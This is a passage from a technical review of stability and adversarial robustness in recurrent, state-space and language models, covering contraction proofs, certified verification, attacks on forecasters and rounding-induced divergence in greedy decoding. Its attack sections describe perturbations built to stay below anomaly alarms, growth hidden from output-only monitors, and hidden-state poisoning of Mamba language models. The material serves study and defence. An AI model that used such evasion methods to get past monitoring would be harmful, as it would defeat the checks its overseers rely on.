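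deviation(k+1) ≤ ρ × deviation(k) + ε.

Two runs that start from the same state are at most ε apart after one step, ε(1 + ρ) after two and ε(1 + ρ + ρ²) after three. The sum approaches ε/(1−ρ) and never exceeds it. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95, the limit is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, or 20 times the error from a single step. The bound reaches half this limit after about 14 steps.

A model reaches this limit if every error pushes in the same direction and deviations shrink no faster than ρ. Independent random errors of the same size partly cancel, and in a one-number state they would typically add up to a deviation of only about 0.03. The limit is more relevant for an attacker or a miscalibrated sensor, which can push in one direction at every step. It also applies to rounding errors, so if rounding moved the state by 0.0005 at each step, the run would stay within 0.01 of exact arithmetic.

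If C is larger than 1, the limit becomes Cε/(1−ρ). The limit grows in proportion to C because C multiplies the effect of every error, not just the first.

The guarantee can fail when a model's outputs are fed back as its inputs. Suppose a state difference of 1 changes the next input enough to move the state by up to g. Each step then multiplies the difference by at most ρ + g, so the guarantee still holds if this sum is below 1. The first section's example with ρ = 0.5 and g = 0.6 fails this test, and its deviations do grow. For a language model, no finite g exists, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change which token is selected.

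### Testing the norm of the weights

The proof that takes the least computation uses one number from each weight matrix. For a plain tanh network, it relies on Miller and Hardt's condition that the largest singular value is below 1. Power iteration can check this quickly, even for large networks.

*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) extends the test to leaky networks, which move only a fraction a of the way to their new state at each step. The guaranteed factor is (1−a) + a‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. If ‖W‖ = 0.9, the factor is 0.9 without a leak (a = 1) and 0.99 with a = 0.1, so the leak makes the memory about ten times as long. The bound on accumulated input error stays the same because the leak also reduces the effect of each input to a tenth.

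Many users of echo state networks find the norm test too strict. *Edge of stability echo state networks* (2023) describes a common rule of thumb, which is to set the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) close to 1 instead. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) explains that the condition of a spectral radius below 1 comes from a linear approximation around the zero state with zero input, and that it is necessary for the echo state property but not sufficient.

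A two-unit tanh network can pass the spectral-radius test and still depend permanently on its starting state for some inputs. Suppose both rows of its weight matrix are (2, −2). Both eigenvalues are then zero, so the spectral radius is as small as possible. If the inputs to the two units are held at 2 and 10, the large input keeps the second unit near 1, where it barely changes, and the first unit follows h(t+1) ≈ tanh(2h(t)). The first unit settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on the starting state, so two runs with the same inputs can stay apart permanently. With zero input, the starting state of the same network has no lasting effect.

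Neither condition settles the networks that fall between the two. Basterrech (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, tested reservoirs in this range and concluded that the actual border seemed closer to the strict condition than to the spectral-radius rule.

A norm test can also help prove that a perturbation won't change a model's answer. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, trained an LSTM to recognise handwritten digits from a sequence of partial views, and rescaled its weights during training until they passed a norm test. They then multiplied the accumulated state error by the largest factors by which the output layer and softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, can magnify it. If the result is smaller than the distance to the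 nearest point where another class would have the highest probability, the answer can't change.

For the one class tested, this gave a permitted deviation of 0.0886 in each feature at every step. The stable model made no mistakes until some way past that deviation, while an unconstrained model failed earlier. At deviations of 0.2 and above, however, the unconstrained model was more accurate. The constraint had little effect on accuracy on clean data, which was between 94.0% and 95.1% with it and 94.6% without it.

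The figure of 0.0886 depends on a step that appears to be wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that softmax with m classes changes by at most 1/√m times the change in its inputs, about 0.32 for ten classes. When two classes share nearly all the probability equally, the factor is 0.5, regardless of the number of classes. Using 0.5 reduces the proven deviation to about 0.056. The tests didn't expose the error because the bound was so loose. The guarantee also covers only changes to features that another network extracted from the image, so it doesn't limit the effect of changing pixels.

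### Searching for a better distance

A model that fails the norm test may still contract in another distance. Such distances usually have the form √(dᵀPd), where d is the deviation and P is a matrix that weights some directions more than others. For a linear model, each step contracts by the factor ρ in this distance if ρ²P − AᵀPA has no negative eigenvalues. This condition is a *matrix inequality*, and for a given ρ a solver can either find a suitable P or show that none exists. Converting the bound to ordinary distance multiplies it by C, the square root of the ratio between P's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

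The two-by-two example, with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), needs such a search. It fails the norm test because its largest singular value is 1.53. Suppose that the second coordinate is measured in units 20 times smaller, so that its values become 20 times larger. The 1 in the matrix then becomes 1/20 = 0.05. Each step keeps 0.9 of the deviation and adds at most 0.05 of it to the first coordinate, so the rescaled deviation shrinks to at most 0.95 of its length. Rescaling makes the initial perturbation look at most 20 times larger and never makes a later deviation look smaller. In the original units, therefore,

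gain(k) ≤ 20 × 0.95ᵏ.

This proves contraction with C = 20 and ρ = 0.95, for a system whose gain actually peaks at about 3.89.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian depends on the state, so one P has to work for every Jacobian the network can have. Using only the range of the activation function's slopes makes this a finite problem, but the result depends on how that range is described. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) notes that conditions which ignore part of the structure can be overly conservative. For example, consider a continuous-time unit that inhibits itself, dh/dt = −h + tanh(−5h). Since tanh never slopes downwards, the feedback can only speed up the decay. A method that assumes only that slopes lie between −1 and 1 has to allow for a slope of −1, which would turn the inhibition into growth, so it can't prove that the unit is stable.

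The search takes a lot of computation for large networks. For a state with 1,000 dimensions, P has about 500,000 unknown entries. Developers who impose the condition during training also have to keep satisfying it as the weights change. Bonassi and colleagues describe adding a penalty to the loss whenever a stability condition fails, and stopping training only once the condition holds. They warn against imposing stability on a model of an unstable system, since the model is then likely to be poor.

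### Networks that contract by construction

Recurrent Equilibrium Networks (RENs), which Revay and colleagues introduced, avoid the search. A REN combines a linear update with a layer of nonlinear units that may feed one another within a single step, so the network solves all their equations at once. A REN is contracting if a certain matrix built from its weights is positive definite, meaning that all the matrix's eigenvalues are positive. Any matrix of the form XᵀX + εI, with a small positive ε, has this property. Training therefore adjusts X, and the program computes the weights from it. Every value of X gives a contracting model, so ordinary gradient descent works without a penalty or a later check.

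Contracting RENs always have a finite sensitivity to their inputs, where sensitivity is the length of the output difference divided by the length of the input difference, each measured over all steps combined. An extended version lets the developer choose a limit on this sensitivity in advance.

Revay and colleagues tested the limit using vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft and networks with 75 state variables, 150 nonlinear units and about 118,000 parameters. They used gradients to search for the input change with the largest effect. The table shows the results for the version whose units don't form loops within a step.

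| Limit set in advance | Largest sensitivity found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

At the three lowest limits, the search came within 8% to 13% of the proven maximum, so the bound can't be far above the true maximum. At a limit of 100, the gap is about 40%. This could be because the bound is loose, the trained network is less sensitive than the limit allows, or the search missed the worst input.

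Greater robustness came with more error, which nearly doubled from the last row to the first. But with contraction alone and no sensitivity limit, the REN had a slightly lower error than an LSTM of similar size. An earlier family of contracting networks, which RENs include as a special case, had an error of 24% on this task, compared with 16% for the REN. Some of the loss in accuracy when developers require stability may therefore come from using too narrow a family of stable models.

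A limit on total sensitivity bounds the combined deviation over a whole run, but not the deviation at each step. An input error of 0.01 at every one of 1,024 steps has a combined Euclidean length of 0.32. With a sensitivity limit of 10, the combined output deviation is at most 3.2, but most of it could occur at a single step. If the input error continues at the same size, the permitted total grows with the length of the run, whereas the input term in incremental stability stays constant.

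RENs can also estimate the state of a system from incomplete measurements. Revay and colleagues trained one with 51 state variables to reconstruct a simulated chemical reaction along a line from a single sensor in the middle. The REN was contracting, although the reaction itself wasn't. It started from a wrong estimate and soon matched the simulation. A second simulation that started from the same wrong values but received no measurements never matched the first.

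For such estimators, they prove that the eventual error is at most 2Ce/(1−ρ), where e is the largest one-step prediction error. This is the accumulated-error formula with an extra factor of 2. Contraction holds by construction, but e has to cover every relevant state and training measures it only on samples, so the bound is only as certain as that value of e. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) addresses how to reduce the number of state variables in a trained REN without losing its guarantees.

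### Convex relaxation over a fixed number of steps

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's method, RNN-SDP, bounds the sensitivity of a network that someone has already trained. It works over a fixed number of steps N:

1. Write the N steps as one long network without feedback, whose inputs are the starting state and all N external inputs.
2. Replace each tanh with a quadratic inequality that any two runs must satisfy, because its slope lies between 0 and 1.
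3. Search for the smallest L such that these inequalities imply that the final output changes by at most L times the combined change in the inputs and the starting state.
4. Repeat for every length from 1 to N and keep the largest L, to cover the outputs along the way.

The second step is a *relaxation*, because the inequalities also allow pairs of runs that the network could never produce. The resulting bound can therefore be too high but never too low. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of problem in which every local optimum is also a global one.

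They tested the method on 100 networks that predicted water levels in a simulated system of three tanks, over up to 100 steps. The bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that the gradient search found for one step, and about 30% above it for long sequences. Restricting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average, apparently because the most sensitive inputs were already in that range.

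Sensitivity was highest for short sequences, where an error in the starting state has had little time to fade. This matters for controllers that restart their model at every decision. The sensitivity limit of a REN applies to runs with the same starting state, so it doesn't cover errors in the starting state.

All the networks had passed the norm test during training, so the results don't show how tight the bound is for networks with temporary growth. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also don't report the number of hidden units. The problem grows with the number of units times the number of steps, so 50 units over 100 steps require a matrix with more than 5,000 rows. The Sudoku solvers' state, with 99,328 numbers, would be far too large for this method.

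### What a loose bound costs

In the two-by-two example, the bound 20 × 0.95ᵏ is about 12.6 at step 9, roughly three times the true peak gain. The bound guarantees that every perturbation has fallen below its initial size by step 59, but this happens by step 35. For an error of 0.01 at every step, the resulting bound on the accumulated deviation is 4, while the true worst case is about 1. A developer who required a peak gain below 10 would reject this model based on the proof, although the model easily meets the requirement.

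The bound is loose partly because it adds 0.9 and 0.05 to get 0.95, while the largest stretch is 0.925. The rest of the looseness depends on the choice of scale. The table uses the exact stretch for five scales.

| Scale of second coordinate (C) | Proven factor per step (ρ) | Gain proven below 1 from step | Proven limit on accumulated deviation, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.995 | 378 | 12.2 |
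| 10 | 0.951 | 47 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.925 | 39 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 0.913 | 41 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 47 | 10.5 |

A small scale gives a good limit on the peak but shows almost no decay, and the proof fails below a scale of about 5.3. Increasing the scale brings the proven long-run factor close to the true value of 0.9, but makes the limit on the peak useless. The five proofs concern the same system, so their limits all hold at once. Together, they show that the gain never exceeds 5.5 and is below 1 from step 39, and that the accumulated deviation stays below 2.1. The true values are about 3.9, step 35 and 1.0.

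For this linear system, one could compute the exact values and skip the proof. That is no longer possible when the same weights are used in a nonlinear network, h(t+1) = tanh(A h(t) + x(t)), because the Jacobian then depends on the inputs. The proof still works unchanged, since the slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot increase the size of any coordinate of the rescaled deviation. Every limit in the table therefore holds for all inputs and any number of steps, which no set of test runs could establish.

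Whether a loose bound is good enough depends on how much accumulated deviation the application can accept. If it can accept 3, the proven limit of 2.1 is low enough. If it can accept only 1.5, the model still meets the requirement, but these proofs don't show it. The developer then has to find a tighter proof, change the model or rely on tests.

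## Adversarial inputs to sequential models

Noise perturbs a model in directions unrelated to its weaknesses, and successive perturbations tend to cancel. An attacker can choose the direction and timing of each change, and can plan a sequence of changes whose effects add up.

Suppose a scalar state follows h(t+1) = 0.95 h(t) + u(t), and an attacker can change each input u(t) by at most 0.01. If every change is +0.01, the deviation in h approaches 0.2, the limit ε/(1−ρ) from the previous section. If each change is instead +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others, the deviation has mean zero and its standard deviation approaches 0.01/√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.032.

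| Steps with changed inputs | Deviation, same sign | Standard deviation, random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.026 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.128 | 0.030 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.185 | 0.032 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.032 | 6.2 |

Testing with random noise would almost never reveal this attack. With random signs, the chance that the deviation exceeds 0.15 at a given step is less than 1 in 50,000. The gap between the effects of the attack and random noise grows as the model's memory gets longer.

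The worst sequence of changes depends on the model. If the update were h(t+1) = −0.95 h(t) + u(t), changes of the same sign would largely cancel and leave a deviation of about 0.005, while alternating signs would reach 0.2. Timing also matters in the two-by-two example from the first section, where a push to the second coordinate has its largest effect nine or ten steps later. An attacker with only one push would therefore make it nine or ten steps before the model's decision.

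An attacker can perturb the input to a sequential model without knowing the whole sequence in advance. In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) treat the perturbations as a control signal that steers the hidden state away from its normal path. They compute each perturbation from the current input and hidden states, without using later inputs. One of their networks, which read images of handwritten digits row by row, classified 96% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and to 30% when the limit was 0.1.

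### The gain from an input sequence to the output

The Lyapunov exponent of the one-number system is ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051, whether the attacker perturbs the input at one step or a hundred. It measures how fast a single small perturbation of the state grows or shrinks, and it doesn't depend on how strongly the inputs move the state or how strongly the state affects the output.

Ranking two systems by their exponents can even give the wrong order of vulnerability. The system h(t+1) = 1.05 h(t) + 0.001 u(t) has a positive exponent but barely reacts to its input. Over 20 steps, input changes of 0.01 can move it by only 0.0003, while the same changes can move the stable system above by 0.128. The unstable system becomes more vulnerable than the stable one after about 140 steps.

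A more useful quantity is the largest gain from the input sequence to the output, which is the largest ratio of output deviation to input change that any permitted sequence of changes can cause over the number of steps that matters for the application. In a linear model, the output deviations equal a matrix H times the input changes, and each entry of H gives the effect of one input on one output.

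The gain depends on how one limits the attacker:

- If each change has a maximum size, the largest gain for one output is the sum of the absolute values in its row of H.
- If the whole sequence has a maximum Euclidean length, the largest gain for one output is the length of its row.
- With the same limit on the whole sequence, the largest gain for all outputs together is the largest singular value of H.

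For the state of the one-number system after 100 steps, the row sum is 19.9 and the row length is 3.2. Multiplying the row length by 0.01 gives the standard deviation in the table's last row. The effect of random noise therefore depends on the row length, while an attacker who can change every input by a fixed amount can exploit the row sum.

In a nonlinear model, the matrix H contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the inputs along one run. Power iteration through the whole run finds the largest singular value of H, which accurately estimates how much the model can amplify small input changes. Larger input changes require a gradient search or a certified bound. Tokens can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so text injected into a language-model loop needs a different test.

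### A state-space forecaster under attack

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, derive this gain for SpaceTime, a state-space model that predicts time series. An encoder reads the last ℓ values in open loop and passes its output to a decoder. The decoder predicts the next h values in closed loop, generating its own inputs.

For a model with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and no nonlinear parts, the effect of past input j on forecast step i is

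H(i, j) = C̄ (Ā + B̄K̄)ⁱ × Σₖ Āˡ⁻¹⁻ᵏ B̄ C Aᵏ⁻ʲ B,

where l in the exponent is the input length ℓ, both i and j start at 0, and k runs from j to ℓ−1. A, B and C belong to the encoder, and the barred matrices to the decoder. K̄ predicts the decoder's next input. Reading from right to left, a change enters the encoder, stays there for k−j steps, passes to the decoder, remains there until the past data end, and then goes through i steps of closed-loop forecasting.

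If the input changes have a combined length of at most 1, the largest possible change in the forecast is exactly the largest singular value of H. The corresponding singular vector is the best attack. The powers in the formula show where errors can grow:

- If A or Ā has a spectral radius above 1, the error bound can grow exponentially with the length of the past input.
- If Ā + B̄K̄ has a spectral radius above 1, the bound can grow exponentially with the forecast horizon.

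For example, a factor of 1.05 per step gives 60-fold growth over 84 past values but only 1.8-fold growth over a 12-step forecast.

To separate these effects, Anand and Pappas replace the exact gain with upper and lower limits based on the largest column sum of H. With 84 past values and 12 forecast steps, the two limits differ by a factor of about 32. Another upper limit grows with the square root of the number of decoder states, but they caution that it may not be tight in practice. Tripling the states from 2 to 6 raises that square root by 73%, but the measured error rose only from 4.04 to 4.11. The limits help a developer see which part of a model to stabilise, but the singular value is a better estimate of the risk.

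In tests of the growth predictions on simplified linear models that forecast a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose steadily with both input length and forecast horizon. The encoders in the models with different input lengths were stable, with spectral radii between 0.87 and 0.93, so encoder instability can't explain the rise with input length. In the models with different horizons, the closed-loop radius was at most 1.0027, which gives growth of only 31% over 100 steps. A longer forecast also contains more values whose errors add to the total. The results agree with the formula's general direction but don't demonstrate exponential growth.

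### Attacks that avoid an alarm

In the main experiments, the attacker had to stay below the threshold of an alarm for suspicious data. Anand and Pappas first trained SpaceTime to predict one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. Without an attack, its average error was 6.5%. They then used adversarial training, which meant using gradients to find harmful input changes and training the model further on the altered data.

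They did this with two alarms, one using an autoencoder, a network that flags inputs it can't reconstruct well, and the other flagging large prediction errors. After training, attacks raised the mean absolute error from 46 to 225 with the autoencoder and from 46 to 108 with the prediction-error alarm. Anand and Pappas consider the autoencoder model more robust because its error per unit of attack size was lower, 0.35 compared with 0.46. But the autoencoder let through attacks more than twice as large, so the total error was about twice as high, which would probably matter more to an electricity supplier.

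The table shows the mean absolute errors on three other datasets.

| | San Francisco traffic | River flow | US births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.012 | 10.6 | 379 |
| Gradient attack, autoencoder alarm | 0.069 | 12.1 | 380 |
| Same attack after adversarial training | 0.065 | 10.1 | 367 |
| Gradient attack, prediction-error alarm | 0.069 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Attack without access to the model, prediction-error alarm | 0.261 | 12.4 | 922 |

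An attack that rescales the past data more than doubles the births model's error, even though the gradient attack barely affects it. The rescaling attack doesn't use the model, and it keeps the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. It works because the forecaster is nearly linear, so larger inputs produce proportionally larger forecasts. A weak gradient search can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

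In these experiments, both kinds of attack use the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate. The river-flow error is lower under one gradient attack than without an attack, so the tests may have differed in more than the alarm.

An attack can also build up in the state without affecting the output. Consider a model with output y(t) = u(t) − 1.39 u(t−1), which remembers only the previous input. If an attacker adds a perturbation to the input that grows by a factor of 1.39 at each step, its effects on the two terms cancel, and the output is normal from the second step on. After 20 more steps the perturbation is over 700 times its original size, and the output jumps when the attack stops. Control engineers call this growth factor an *unstable zero*, and Anand and Pappas found one of size 1.39 in a trained encoder. Limiting the size of the perturbation at each step would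 stop this growth, but an alarm that monitors only the output could miss it.

### Verifying recurrent classifiers

An attack makes a classifier give the wrong answer only if it eliminates the classifier's *margin*, the correct class's score minus the next-highest score. As with the digit-reading LSTM in the previous section, an upper limit on how much input changes can reduce the margin can prove that the answer won't change.

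Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, developed an early method for proving such a limit for recurrent classifiers. For a given input sequence, it works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum size for the input changes.
2. Enclose each nonlinear function between two straight lines. For the products in an LSTM's gates, use two planes.
3. Combine these limits from the output back to the inputs, to find the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class.
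4. Increase the permitted change if the correct class is certain to win, and reduce it otherwise. Repeat until the largest provable change is found.

On a server with 16 graphics processors, the calculation took about four hours for 1,000 examples with 4-step LSTMs and a day with 14-step LSTMs. The provable change generally shrank as the number of steps increased.

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives up the guarantee to run faster. It estimates the probability that an answer stays the same k steps after a random replacement of one input, such as a word in a film review. To avoid testing every replacement, it groups similar network states into a simpler probabilistic model. It took 0.03 seconds per input, compared with 52.8 minutes for POPQORN.

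The two results concern different questions. If 99 of 100 equally likely replacements leave the answer unchanged, Marble's score is 99%, but an attacker could still choose the hundredth. Marble's definition also allows only one input to change, so it doesn't cover a sequence of small changes that add up.

### Whether stability implies robustness

A stable model can be easy to fool if an input lies near a decision boundary. Suppose the one-number system with the factor 0.95 classifies an input by the sign of its final state. An attacker who can lower the final state by 0.2 can change the classification if that state is 0.15, but not if it is 0.25. The exponent is the same in both cases, and no single perturbation grows.

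Deka and colleagues found that a network that recognised activities from motion sensors was much more vulnerable to attack on some activities than on others. Their attack changed "standing" to "sitting" in every case tested, but it made the network misclassify only 21% of the recordings of people lying down. Standing and sitting produce similar signals, so the margin between them is probably small.

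Temporary growth can also be enough for an attack. In the two-by-two example, a single push of 0.01 to the second coordinate keeps the first more than 0.03 away from its original path from step 5 to step 18. If the margin is 0.03 and the model decides during those steps, the answer can change even though the deviation later disappears.

Tests of trained state-space models also show that stability isn't enough to make them robust to attack. Qi, Luo and colleagues tested five models that read small colour photographs one pixel at a time in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024). S4, DSS, S5 and Mega use fixed update matrices, which limit the output error if the model is stable, while Mamba computes its update from the input. The table gives accuracy with and without AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The adversarial training method is TRADES.

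| Model | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8% | 0.96% | 63.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 76.0% | 0.62% | 65.1% | 32.6% |
| S5 | 70.3% | 0.48% | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| Mega | 79.1% | 0.84% | 71.0% | 37.5% |
| Mamba | 72.6% | 0.43% | 60.9% | 29.9% |

After normal training, every model was almost always wrong under attack, including those with a limit on their output error. Such a limit doesn't help if it is larger than the margin. Adversarial training improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

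Amplification inside a model didn't predict its robustness well. After adversarial training, the state-space part of Mamba increased the difference between normal and attacked inputs more than 40-fold, a far larger increase than in the other models. Yet Mamba was about as accurate under attack as S4 and more accurate than S5. Other parts of the network can reduce the difference before it reaches the output.

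Qi and colleagues' argument that Mamba's error could become almost infinite as its step size Δ approaches zero appears to be wrong. It relies on a matrix inverse that grows like 1/Δ, but two other factors in the full formula each shrink in proportion to Δ, so the product approaches zero. The measured 40-fold increase must have another cause.

Making a model's internal state more stable doesn't necessarily improve its output. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) describes a training penalty that made the internal states of Mamba-based forecasters smaller and reduced violations of a stability condition. Forecast errors on corrupted data stayed the same because the rest of the network already damped much of the disturbance. The corruptions included noise, spikes and missing blocks, but no deliberate attacks.

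In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), the strongest gradient attack raised the mean squared error of a Mamba forecaster 17-fold and that of a transformer less than twofold. Neither model could usefully predict returns even without the attack, so these results don't show which architecture is more robust.

An attacker can even aim for low amplification. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) and *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) report that some inputs can make Mamba-based language models lose earlier context. A test that only checks whether perturbations grow would miss this failure, because the model loses both errors and useful information faster than it should.

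## Small numerical differences in language-model text

Rounding errors alone can make a language model write different texts from the same prompt, even if it always picks the most probable token (*greedy decoding*). These errors depend on the number format, the type and number of processors, and how many other requests the server handles at the same time.

### From a rounding error to a different word

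The texts part in four steps:

1. The computer adds the same numbers in a different order or format, so it rounds them differently.
2. The error passes through the layers and slightly changes the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens.
3. As long as the same token has the highest score in both runs, the texts are identical. The difference remains hidden in the model's internal numbers, some of which later tokens read.
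4. At some point the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, and the error reverses their order. Each run then reads its own choice as input, and the texts continue separately.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first step. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, then 1, gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The order of addition varies because processors split long sums in ways that depend on the hardware and the batch (the group of requests processed together).

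The paper also shows the probabilities at the word where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, which is the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, and the second to almost no difference. A single rounding step may therefore have changed the word.

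The *token gap* is the difference between the highest and second-highest token scores. Rounding changes which of these two tokens ranks first if it raises the second token's score relative to the first's by more than the gap. With a gap of 0.03, an error that lowers the highest score by 0.02 and raises the second-highest by 0.02 changes the choice, while an error that raises both by 0.02 does not.

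Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, prove this condition and compare models in BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same processor. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two formats produced different texts for 59 of 100 maths problems. The internal error after the last layer was about the same size in the pairs that diverged (1.02) as in those that didn't (1.14), but the token gap was about 0.04 in the first group and 5.7 in the second. Part of the difference in token gap is due to the method, because the researchers measured the first group at the step where the texts diverged, which requires a small gap. The similarity in internal error is therefore more informative.

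Changing the batch has the same kind of effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a half-billion-parameter model in FP16 on the same 32,640 prediction steps, once alone and once in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, and at all of them the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05. Gaps that small occurred at 4.3% of all steps, and the top token changed at 4.4% of those.

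### How long the hidden difference lasts

Jaca and colleagues perturbed the prompt's vectors once, so any later effect had to come from that change. Within one pass through the model, the perturbation grew in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last layers. Attention and feed-forward layers can amplify a perturbation, while normalisation counteracts the growth.

To find out what carries the perturbation from token to token, they limited attention to the most recent w tokens:

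- With w = 1, the runs never parted, because no token could read an earlier one.
- With very small windows, they parted almost at once.
- With intermediate windows, they never parted. The two runs wrote identical tokens until the perturbed prompt was out of view.
- With large windows, they parted consistently, but later.

With an attention window of w tokens, each layer can attend to at most the previous w − 1 tokens, so in this 28-layer model a numerical difference that changes no token can last for at most 28 × (w − 1) tokens. With unlimited attention, the model can always attend to the prompt, so the difference can last as long as the text.

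Rounding adds new errors at every step, so a token can change even if no earlier error has lasted. Du and colleagues tested how often this happens with TinyLlama. They took the text that the two formats shared before diverging and recomputed the next token in each format, without using the numbers stored during generation. The formats again chose different tokens in 34 of the 59 cases. They agreed in the other 25, which suggests that those changes depended on differences stored from earlier steps. However, some of the 25 may have agreed by chance, because recomputing also rounds the whole context differently.

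The errors don't seem to build up much along the text. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the typical shift in the token gap was only about 5% larger late in the text than early on when the text was supplied to the model, and 18% larger when the model generated it. The gap itself varies far more from step to step.

### First-divergence time

The *first-divergence time* is the number of tokens generated until two runs first choose different tokens. It measures when a difference becomes visible in the text, not how fast the hidden difference grows.

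Suppose that two runs with the same text so far have a constant chance p of choosing different tokens at the next step. The share of pairs that are still identical after n tokens is then (1−p)ⁿ, and half of all pairs have parted after

n = ln 2 / (−ln(1−p)) tokens.

With p = 0.001, half of the pairs would have diverged after about 693 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily write, only about one pair in 22,000 would still be identical.

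Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's counts show that p depends strongly on the number format. They repeated the batch test on one type of processor in three formats, including the 32-bit format FP32. The last column gives the formula's results.

| Format | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps | Chance per token | Tokens until half of all pairs part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 320 | 0.98% | 70 |
| FP16 | 45 | 0.14% | 502 |
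| FP32 | 0 | Probably below 0.01% | More than about 7,500 |

Finding no changes in 32,640 FP32 steps doesn't prove that the chance of a change is zero. If the steps are independent, the result is still compatible with a true chance of up to about 0.009%.

The constant-chance formula worked well in a test with generated answers to maths problems. A fine-tuned model's choice of token changed at 197 of about 30,000 steps, and its answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula predicts that about 54% of the answers would differ between batch sizes, and 53.8% did.

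A constant chance of diverging at each token fits TinyLlama's results less well. If the chance had been constant up to the maximum length of 256 tokens, about 16 of the 59 divergences would have come within the first 50 tokens and 29 after token 100, but the actual numbers were 33 and 11. Some prompts may lead to near-ties between candidate tokens early, and some answers may have ended before token 256. A test should therefore report how many pairs had diverged by several points in the text and how many never diverged. The medians of 34 to 50 tokens that Du and colleagues report for most of their models cover only the pairs that diverged.

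A long first-divergence time under rounding also says little about an attacker, who can choose a prompt that leads to a close call.

### Tests across hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested how much results vary between ordinary computing set-ups. They ran four models with greedy decoding on five maths and programming benchmarks, using two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each of these twelve set-ups in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

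Across twelve runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the text differed between runs for over 90% of MATH500 benchmark problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. These shares aren't comparable with those for single pairs of runs, because twelve runs have more chances to differ than two.

The table gives standard deviations across the twelve set-ups. For length, the value is the average of the standard deviations for each problem. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems. The first two models are reasoning models.

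| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, BF16 (points) | MATH500 accuracy, BF16 (points) | MATH500 length, BF16 (tokens) | MATH500 length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 4,015 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 53 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 124 | 3 |

The 9.15 points on AIME'24 correspond to fewer than three problems, so much of the variation comes from the benchmark's small size. On MATH500, the reasoning models varied far more than the other models in answer length but only slightly more in accuracy. The reasoning models were allowed 32,768 tokens per answer and the others 2,048, so the reasoning models' outputs had more chances to diverge and more room to differ afterwards.

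Du and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, so length matters less in their comparison. They report that exact agreement between BF16 and FP16 was 10 to 15 percentage points lower in reasoning-tuned models than in instruction-tuned models of the same size, and that very small token gaps were 1.7 times as common. This suggests that reasoning text has more of these small gaps per token. But they also report that the instruction-tuned models in this comparison, two versions of Qwen2.5, gave different texts for every prompt tested. Their agreement would then be zero, and the reasoning-tuned models could not score lower. The 10 to 15 point difference may have been measured under other test conditions, and it is tentative until someone repeats the comparison.

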